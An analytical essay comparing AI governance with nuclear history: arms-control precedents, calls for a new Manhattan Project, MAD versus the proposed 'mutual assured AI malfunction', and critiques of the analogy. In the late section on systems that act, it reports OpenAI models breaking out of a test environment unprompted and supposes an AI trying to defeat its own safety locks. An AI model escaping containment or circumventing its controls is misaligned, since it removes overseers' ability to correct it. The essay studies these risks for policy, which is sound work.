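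How much a country risks by accepting limits on AI depends partly on what a lead in AI would allow a rival to do. The political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. If he is right, neither the United States nor China could use superior AI to disarm the other, and both could accept limits with less fear of ruin. But according to Perry World House, some other contributors consider traditional arms control unsuited to AI that matches human abilities, and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

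Supporters of an agreement have a stronger reply to Boudreaux and colleagues. Nuclear weapons endanger a country mainly when somebody else has them, so each side had to build an arsenal before the other felt vulnerable. A superintelligence that escaped human control would also endanger the country that built it, as igniting the atmosphere would have. No sane government would have exploded a bomb that it expected to ignite the atmosphere, however far ahead it was. Leaders who expected superintelligence to be similarly disastrous for their own country would already see both sides as vulnerable, without an arms race.

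Governments would have to believe that losing control of AI is a real danger before they agreed to limit its development. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, while AI's economic and military benefits are much easier to see. A government that thinks the danger is small, or that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, still has a reason to keep developing AI. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable situation would look like and why restraint would benefit them all.

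In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich calls the common account that Hiroshima created that understanding for nuclear weapons too simple. The dates support her. The partial test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, the NPT came after 23, and a treaty eliminating a single class of missiles came after 42. Governments had time to learn slowly because neither the Cuban crisis nor the several false alarms of those years led to nuclear war. They might not have that time with AI if the first serious loss of control left no chance to recover.

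Smaller forms of cooperation can begin sooner. Jeffrey Ding, another researcher in Hatz's review, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple ideas were fairly easy to share, but complex systems required engineers from both sides to work closely together. That took a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Rivals could probably exchange warnings about AI incidents long before they would let each other's engineers examine their most advanced models.

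A treaty that limits those models will have to avoid Baruch's mistake about which side acts first. A plan that required China to reveal its chips and laboratories while American companies kept training larger systems would fail for the reason Wallace gave in 1946. The SALT freeze applied to both sides at once. Under an AI equivalent, the leading country would stop at the same time as its rivals, which the United States has never offered to do.

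## The view that AI rivals can be deterred or outraced

A government that does not trust its rivals to keep an agreement on AI can borrow two other strategies from the nuclear age. It can try to build the most powerful AI before they do, as the United States did with the bomb, or threaten a response that would outweigh the benefits of building it. The wartime race is weak support for racing, because Germany had no serious bomb programme and the Soviet Union caught up within four years. Deterrence may have helped keep the nuclear peace, though scholars disagree about how much. The version proposed for AI lacks several features that made nuclear threats believable.

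### The calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive domains. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that the countries that first exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

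Three months later the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where the original Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, according to the radio station WPLN, and he called it critical that the United States win. Wright promised less than the commission wanted. He announced that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI, and he had just helped launch a joint session for more than 1,000 of its scientists and OpenAI employees.

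The best argument for racing is that a hostile power might otherwise develop superhuman AI first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, oppose an all-out race but describe this danger. They expect that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disarm its nuclear rivals. They also quote Dario Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become a durable one, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. If that is right, a country that finishes second may never catch up, and a country that holds back out of caution may lose to a careless rival.

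### The race against Germany

The physicists who urged Franklin Roosevelt to act in 1939 reasoned in much the same way. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered fission in December 1938. By the following April the German war office had a secret nuclear project, and nobody in Washington or London could safely assume it would fail.

The German bomb project failed partly through avoidable mistakes. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) compares the efforts of the five major powers that attempted a bomb during the war. German scientists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and ruled it out for reactors. That left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Germans also arranged the uranium in their test reactors in layers and didn't try a lattice, which works better, until February 1945, a few weeks before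 Allied troops arrived.

The larger reason is that Germany never tried on anything like the American scale. Its leaders decided against an all-out effort in 1942, the year the United States began one. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years as it had in the previous three, and the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

The Allies did not know this. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States, which had started their programmes largely out of fear of a German bomb, did so little to find out whether one existed. American agents began looking in earnest only after the Normandy landings of June 1944, so for most of the war the United States raced to build a bomb without knowing whether Germany was building one.

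Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when many officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States hurried to close this "missile gap". In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, fewer than the United States.

People who favour racing today can fairly reply that China's AI industry is real. By December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. China's goal is less clear. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that influential people there seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Before committing to a race, a government would want to know whether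 its rival has the same goal, a question the Allies neglected.

### How long the lead lasted

The Soviet Union, a wartime ally, spied on the Manhattan Project with great success. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on whether a bomb was feasible. American scientists saw the British findings at about the same time, perhaps slightly later.

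Some of the stolen information corrected basic errors. Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they had no practical way to make. In March 1943 they learned from espionage that natural uranium would work and that a reactor would also produce plutonium for a bomb. Two years later Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material totalled 10,000 typed pages. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years, so without it the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949.

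The Soviets also learned about the American bomb project without spies. Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had vanished from the journals, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that such a weapon was possible, and Stalin's government immediately expanded its own programme. That month the US government published a general account of the project. A later edition left out one sentence about by-products that can shut down a reactor, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions line by line realised that the subject must be important.

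The United States had an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, and later leads were shorter. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. The two countries' first long-range missiles entered service about a year apart.

Ord bases his advice not to leave AI safety research until last on this record. Even under security like the Manhattan Project's, he expects key ideas to leak within two months to two years, which would leave the leader "almost no lead time" for such research. He acknowledges that unusual sympathy for communism in the West helped Soviet spies, but he guesses that spying will remain effective and suggests that a belief in openness could now motivate leaks.

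AI may be easier to steal than the bomb was. Fuchs could hand over a design, but Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished system and needs only the chips to run it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

The value of a lead also depends on what a country can do with it. While the United States alone had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American monopoly did not bring dominance, partly because the United States had few bombs and was unwilling to start another war. A lead in AI could be worth more if it compounds, as Amodei expects, but the Manhattan Project is not evidence that it will.

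Racing also adds to the danger. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which the risk is especially high when competitors are closely matched, and investment in safety can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further and argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they expect such a race to raise the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of AI, and to weaken liberal democracy.

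The racers assume that whoever builds superintelligence first can dominate everyone else. If that is true, everyone else has a reason to attack before the leader finishes, which could start a war.

### How mutual assured destruction works

During the Cold War, each superpower worried that the other might strike first and destroy its weapons on the ground. They reached mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each could destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither could gain by starting a nuclear war.

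MAD depends first on forces that can survive an attack. The superpowers put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines, which are very hard to find at sea, so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set the standard that after absorbing a Soviet attack, the United States should still be able to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of the country's industry.

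The victim also has to detect the attack and know who launched it. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radar can track its path. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to cross between the two countries, which gives leaders a little time to respond. Its path shows which country it came from, unless a submarine fired it, and during the Cold War there were few suspects.

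Finally, the attacker has to believe that the victim would retaliate and that its missiles would get through. The superpowers restricted missile defences in 1972 partly to ensure that missiles could still reach their targets. It is harder to convince the attacker that the victim would retaliate, because a leader whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying someone else's. But an attacker would have to be almost certain that the victim would hold back, and no sensible government would risk its existence on that.

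Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear weapons do not launch themselves and that both governments understood their situation. A country could therefore keep a large arsenal without much fear of the weapons themselves, although the false alarms of the Cold War show that MAD still risked accidental war.

### Did deterrence keep the peace?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAD has helped prevent nuclear war throughout this century and much of the last. Many scholars agree. The historian John Lewis Gaddis counted nuclear weapons among the main causes of what he called the "long peace" after 1945, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought them so stabilising that he welcomed their gradual spread to more countries.

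John Mueller, who now criticises AI alarmism, argued in the 1980s that the bomb was essentially irrelevant to the peace between the superpowers. He thought the Second World War had shown them how terrible a major war would be, and that both were fairly satisfied with the world that followed it. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening to imagine, but anyone reasonably content with life will avoid both.

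The record of past wars has not settled whether nuclear deterrence works. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, though all four had nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though it had the bomb. Defenders of deterrence point out that all these wars stayed limited, as they would expect if the combatants feared nuclear escalation.

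Statistical studies conflict too. A 2009 analysis by Robert Rauchhaus found that two countries with nuclear weapons were far less likely to go to war with each other. In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller noted that such results implied that war was about 2.7 million times less likely, which is hard to believe. Using methods they considered better, they found no significant reduction in the likelihood of war. Modest changes in method can reverse the result because there are so few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals and so few wars between them.

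Deterrence also cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against opponents that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo that developed after Hiroshima.

Deterrence probably did make leaders more careful in crises such as the one over Cuba, when both sides backed away from a war they knew could destroy them. How much it contributed to peace over the whole period is unknown. The answer matters for AI because, if Mueller is right, the superpowers kept the peace largely because they could live with the existing order, whereas *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that either the United States or China would be content with an inferior position in AI.

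### From MAD to MAIM

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed an AI counterpart to MAD called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any of them from seizing AI dominance.

They argue that the danger created by the race would give states good reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project, whether they expected the rival to keep control of the system or lose it. These states could begin by covertly degrading the training of a model, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres or power plants. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for superintelligence.

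Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as both a description of how states will behave anyway and a condition governments should strengthen. They want states to say in advance what would provoke them, agree on a ladder of escalating responses, and let each other check what their AI projects are doing.

AI projects are easy targets at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. The Allied raids on the Norwegian heavy-water plant are an early example of what MAIM would involve, although they took place in wartime.

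### When the threat is enough

A threat deters when the expected loss from going ahead is greater than the expected gain. Suppose a state is deciding whether to attempt superintelligence. Let *G* be what it gains if it succeeds and *C* what it loses if a rival stops it, both compared with not trying. Let *d* be the chance that the rival detects the project in time, and *s* the chance that the rival, having detected it, attacks and succeeds in stopping it. The state is deterred if

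*d* × *s* × *C* > (1 − *d* × *s*) × *G*

For an example with invented numbers, let the gain and the loss both be 100 units and let *s* be 80%.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss | Expected gain | Is the state deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 28 | Yes |
| 70% | 56 | 44 | Yes |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | No |
| 30% | 24 | 76 | No |

The threat stops working once the chance of detection falls below 62.5%. A state that wanted to race could therefore escape deterrence by hiding its project better, even if its rival's weapons and resolve stayed the same.

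The result also depends on how much success is worth. If it were worth 1,000 units, because it meant permanent security or control of the world, even certain detection would not deter a state, since the expected gain would be 200 and the expected loss only 80. MIRI argues the same point without numbers, saying that the more total the stakes are, the less the prospect of a setback will deter a state.

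Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a related problem. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. On this view *C* is small, because sabotage costs the state little more than the money it has wasted. If the state stood to lose 10 units and gain 100, the rival would need a 91% chance of both detecting and stopping the project to deter it. The rival would have to threaten punishment beyond the project itself, such as attacks on other industries, which brings the two countries closer to war.

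The formula assumes that a state benefits from succeeding. If a government expected to lose control of a superintelligence, *G* would be near or below zero, and no threat would be needed to deter it.

### Can a rival see the project and know when to strike?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves bit by bit. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. They also think developers might train models across scattered sites or in hidden data centres. Even a rival that could see every computer might misjudge what the AI running on them could do.

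Hendrycks has proposed a specific threshold, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. He expects such a fleet would take months to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. MIRI answers that the process might be too fast for that, and that a model built to excel at programming would be useful for AI research whether or not its developers intended it. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, so foreign spies are unlikely to do better.

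Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the power grid. This shows that vagueness about the size of an attack is tolerable. The example is a weaker guide to AI, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but two governments might honestly disagree about whether a company had automated its research.

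The paper's other answer is that states under threat of sabotage would agree to inspections, which would make the danger easier to see and let them set earlier and clearer limits. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project it cannot see, and so cannot use that threat to demand inspections. It would have to threaten something else that the rival values, which would look like blackmail.

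MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at activities that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering huge numbers of them in one place. That would give governments far more warning, but they would have to stop much of AI development, including work that would never have become dangerous.

### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Sabotaging an AI project is less final than destroying a city with a nuclear warhead, because developers can restore a damaged model from its last saved copy and rebuild a data centre. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only ever slowed them down. The sample is small and the players were not running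 real governments, so this is suggestive at most.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may choose safer ways of developing AI if those are less likely to provoke an attack. A rival that hardened its facilities and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments have agreements they can verify.

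This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it weakens the comparison with MAD, because a nuclear threat that only delayed the attacker would not have deterred anyone. The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to protect its data centres as well as it can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

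### Punishing development instead of use

Under MAD, a country faces retaliation only if it uses its nuclear weapons, however many it owns. Under MAIM, a state would attack its rival for building AI, before the rival had harmed anyone. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Governments would have to reverse that judgement for MAIM to work.

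Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and say that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

The history of such attacks gives limited support to this comparison. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered a strike on China in 1969, but neither government went ahead. No country has openly bombed the weapons programme of a rival that already had a substantial nuclear arsenal, and MAIM's threat depends on the belief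 that China or the United States would do so.

The risk of nuclear retaliation could deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project. As Wildeford and Delaney point out, the 2018 American review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Covert sabotage would lower that risk, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. The prospect of anonymous attacks might well discourage a developer. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a warning is hard to understand if its sender is unknown. The victim might blame the wrong country or mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault.

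The most persuasive reply from MAIM's defenders is that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments with poor intelligence and a fear of sudden breakthroughs might attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM, so the proposal should be compared with an unmanaged race rather than with peace. The regular talks and agreed warnings it recommends would probably make such a race safer, even if the threat of sabotage proved weak.

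### How likely is it to work?

Delaney has tried to quantify the theory by splitting it into three steps. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the country that feels threatened, though the roles could be reversed.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
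| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and the steps are not fully independent because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. His estimate still shows that someone can find every step more likely than not and yet expect the whole theory to fail.

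He doubts the first step mainly because nuclear weapons might protect China even from a superintelligence. Governments can cut their launch systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile at once would probably miss some. James Fearon similarly argues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If they are right, China would have less to fear from an American lead and less reason to attack. The United States would also gain less by racing.

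Some researchers at RAND take a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States become resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances in AI. Submarines and silos gave each superpower a similar resilience, which let it wait out a crisis without launching first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two governments. A country that could survive coming second would be under less pressure to race or attack, but nobody has shown that such resilience is possible against a superintelligence.

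Governments will have to choose between some of these policies, because racing and MAIM require opposite kinds of data centre. A country trying to win the race would bury or spread out its computers and keep its progress secret. A country that wanted MAIM to work would build them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney suggests that it would also stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity so that rivals could see what it was doing. But weaker security would let in thieves too, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

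## The view that the comparison misleads

Some critics think people should stop comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because the comparison makes some policies look promising even though they relied on features of nuclear weapons that AI lacks. They are right about several of those policies. But the differences they point to do not show that AI is safe, and some of those differences suggest AI will be harder to manage. Defenders of the comparison reply that nuclear history is a useful source of ideas even where the two technologies differ. That is a fair defence of using the comparison to think about policy, but not of using it to estimate the chance of extinction.

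### Ten similarities and ten differences

The political scientist Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the nuclear comparison seems to have become the dominant one. AI companies have encouraged it. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for AI.

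In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten features that AI shares with nuclear weapons and ten that only AI has. They consider the differences more significant, but with ten features on each list, counting them can't show whether that is right. A difference weakens an argument from nuclear history only if it concerns whatever caused the nuclear outcome.

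| Nuclear weapons | AI | Inference this weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A type of weapon | A general-purpose technology | Governments can ban the dangerous form and share the peaceful one |
| Governments own them | Companies build AI, then sell or publish it | A deal among a few governments can stop the spread |
| Hiroshima showed what they do | Experts dispute the danger | A shared shock will bring governments together |
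| They do nothing until someone uses them | Systems can take steps nobody ordered | Restraining the owners is enough |
| Investors had no stake in the first bomb | Trillions of dollars depend on AI | Developers can stop if the work looks too dangerous |

### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

AI Frontiers calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity.

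Klyman and Piliero explain that AI's peaceful uses can't be separated from its dangerous ones the way nuclear technology's can. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. The United States relies on this in its arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. But an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could just as easily write disinformation.

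This is a serious problem for proposals that copy the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because a government cannot share the peaceful technology and withhold the dangerous one if both are the same program.

But Klyman and Piliero make the line between civilian and military nuclear technology sound sharper than it is. France separates plutonium from spent fuel to use in its power stations. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, which is why Iran's enrichment plants caused such a long dispute. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Governments had to decide which activities came too close to making a bomb, and they still disagree about some of them.

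Nuclear inspectors at least know which materials to look for. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting on lessons from the nuclear age, Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb. The IAEA can therefore say in advance how much of each is a cause for concern. The danger of an AI model depends on its data, training and design as well as on computing power, and nobody can yet name an equivalent amount.

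AI's many uses also change what countries compete for. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though many accept it for military AI. The superpowers could cap their missiles without making their citizens poorer, but a cap on all AI could deprive a country of new medicines and economic growth.

None of this prevents governments from limiting a few exceptionally capable systems while leaving other AI alone. Nor does it show that those systems are harmless, since electricity's many uses are not the reason it cannot escape human control.

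### Private firms and public release

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes in secret and own all of today's nuclear weapons, whereas AI is mainly a private industry. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting complained that people in Washington keep citing the Manhattan Project as the model for AI. They said this obscures the fact that the US government is not the main builder of AI systems and cannot manage them through central secrecy or direct control.

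AI companies also offer their most powerful products to the public. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes on the trouble with the nuclear-AI analogy, nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. Intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing when a country ships reactors or centrifuges abroad. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. In 2024 they wrote that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. By December 2026 the free models trailed the best by about three months.

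An agreement among governments could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, but it could still affect which models companies build. Klyman and Piliero accept that few organisations can obtain enough advanced chips to build the leading models, and that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power. Private ownership and public release are therefore good reasons to doubt that governments could contain a released model, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could limit its training.

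Gibbons sees a parallel in who makes the decisions. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may harm millions of people, although the harm comes later, when others misuse it. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polls she cites, and some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision to launch.

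Requiring a second signature would be a weaker safeguard for AI, because it would not stop a competitor from releasing a similar model. Gibbons thinks analysts have also paid too little attention to how nuclear safety compares with AI safety and to the effects of calling AI a new Manhattan Project. She argues that all three subjects show why the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to build it would leave less time for this.

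In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. American nuclear history gives some support for putting domestic governance first. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, 17 years before the first treaty to limit nuclear tests.

### Hiroshima and a disputed danger

The world learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that atomic weapons existed and what they could do. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope policymakers will regulate AI without needing a similar catastrophe. Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It might instead improve gradually while companies and armed forces adopt it, and slowly change the balance of power, as electricity and aviation did.

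If so, people who expect a shock to unite governments may be disappointed. Even Hiroshima did not unite them quickly. Governments also found it hard to tell what weapons their rivals had. When American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed over whether a weapon or some kind of accident had produced them. Panda writes that President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviets had a bomb well after that. A rival's breakthrough in AI might be even harder to recognise, which would complicate any plan to deter one.

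Participants at the meeting contrasted the certain and fairly well understood effects of nuclear weapons with the uncertain risks of AI. But the effects of a nuclear war are much less certain and well understood than those of a single explosion.

In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is less like a nuclear attack than a nuclear winter, in which disruption spreads unpredictably through global systems. Their examples of AI's disruption are disinformation that makes people distrustful, algorithms that polarise them, and synthetic media that harms democracy. They say people who equate AI with a nuclear attack are relying on an image from the early Cold War, before researchers understood the wider effects of such an attack. They warn that picturing AI as a bomb could revive the "all-or-nothing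 thinking" behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race.

The comparison with nuclear winter fits harms that build up indirectly, but it leaves out a sudden loss of control over AI. It is not reassuring, because famine could be the deadliest part of a nuclear war. But scientists can describe each physical step from soot to failed harvests, even if they dispute the amounts, while the steps from online distrust to a disaster on that scale are much vaguer.

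### Devices that wait and systems that act

A nuclear weapon stays where it is until somebody moves or launches it. It might go off by accident, but it does not look for ways around its own safety switches. AI systems can carry out long tasks by themselves, and in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment without anyone asking them to.

Nuclear treaties, deterrence and the taboo on using the bomb all work by influencing the people who give the orders. Influencing people would not be enough if an AI system had escaped their control.

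Electronic locks are a small example of the problem. The United States developed permissive action links, which prevent a nuclear weapon from working without the right code, and, according to Klyman and Piliero, shared the technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would be glad to see its rivals use. This is a sensible aim, but unlike the lock on a bomb, which has to keep out only people, a lock on a very capable AI system might also have to withstand the system's own attempts to open it.

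The long record of not using nuclear weapons has no close counterpart in AI either. AI companies earn money by running their models, and they must run a model to find out whether it is safe. A taboo on AI would therefore have to cover particular uses or forbid building certain systems.

Panda draws one lesson from the Cuban missile crisis that does apply to AI. He argues that the crisis arose less from the bomb itself than from misperception, poor communication and organisational failings. The companies and armed forces that use AI can fail in the same ways, so a system that reliably followed its instructions could still cause a disaster if they rushed it into service. Panda also recommends checking the reliability of people who operate powerful AI systems, as the United States does for staff with nuclear duties. He cites reported cases of people whose behaviour changed after interacting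 with AI.

### What stopping would cost

The historian Adam Tooze sees the decisive difference as economic. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he contrasts the "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" of the 1940s with an AI industry that runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash. The project had contractors but no shareholders, and DuPont, which built its large plutonium reactors, agreed to a fee of one dollar on top of its costs.

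AI development involves far more money than the Manhattan Project did. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of US economic output a year. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion, so the AI investment would be more than 200 times as large.

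A chief executive who wanted to stop developing AI today would have to persuade investors and lenders, and a government that feared a recession would have its own reason to let the work continue. People who compare AI developers with J. Robert Oppenheimer tend instead to treat the decision to continue as a matter of conscience for a few brilliant individuals.

Tooze is convincing about these incentives, but the cost of stopping would depend on what a government stopped. If it only barred companies from training more capable models, they could still use their data centres to run the models they already had. Share prices would probably fall, because investors have paid for future progress, but how far is hard to say. Powerful economic interests also came to support nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about this "military-industrial complex". The superpowers still limited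 their arsenals, although far less money was at stake than with AI.

### Would another comparison work better?

Klyman and Piliero suggest learning from technologies that governments could not contain but could agree to use with restraint. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though neither could stop the other from acquiring the tools to do so. The Incidents at Sea Agreement restrained American and Soviet ships from operating dangerously close to each other and required notice of risky manoeuvres. A version for AI could require governments to report dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, which would be a useful rule for AI because private firms lead the industry.

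These precedents suit software and private companies better than the NPT does, but they also have weaknesses. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the cyber pledge. Klyman and Piliero also mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

Rules about conduct also depend on somebody choosing how to behave. A company that lost control of its AI would not have decided to break a rule. Preventing such an accident would require rules on how companies build and test their systems, and Klyman and Piliero do propose that governments require risk assessments before deployment.

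### Too frightening or too comforting

The critics disagree about how the comparison misleads. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think it encourages people to imagine sudden annihilation and distracts them from harms that are already happening. Tooze thinks it is too comforting. In his account, people who feel uncertain about the future look to history and find a reassuring story in which leaders managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. He notices that they talk about the Manhattan Project more than Hiroshima. He worries that they will underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

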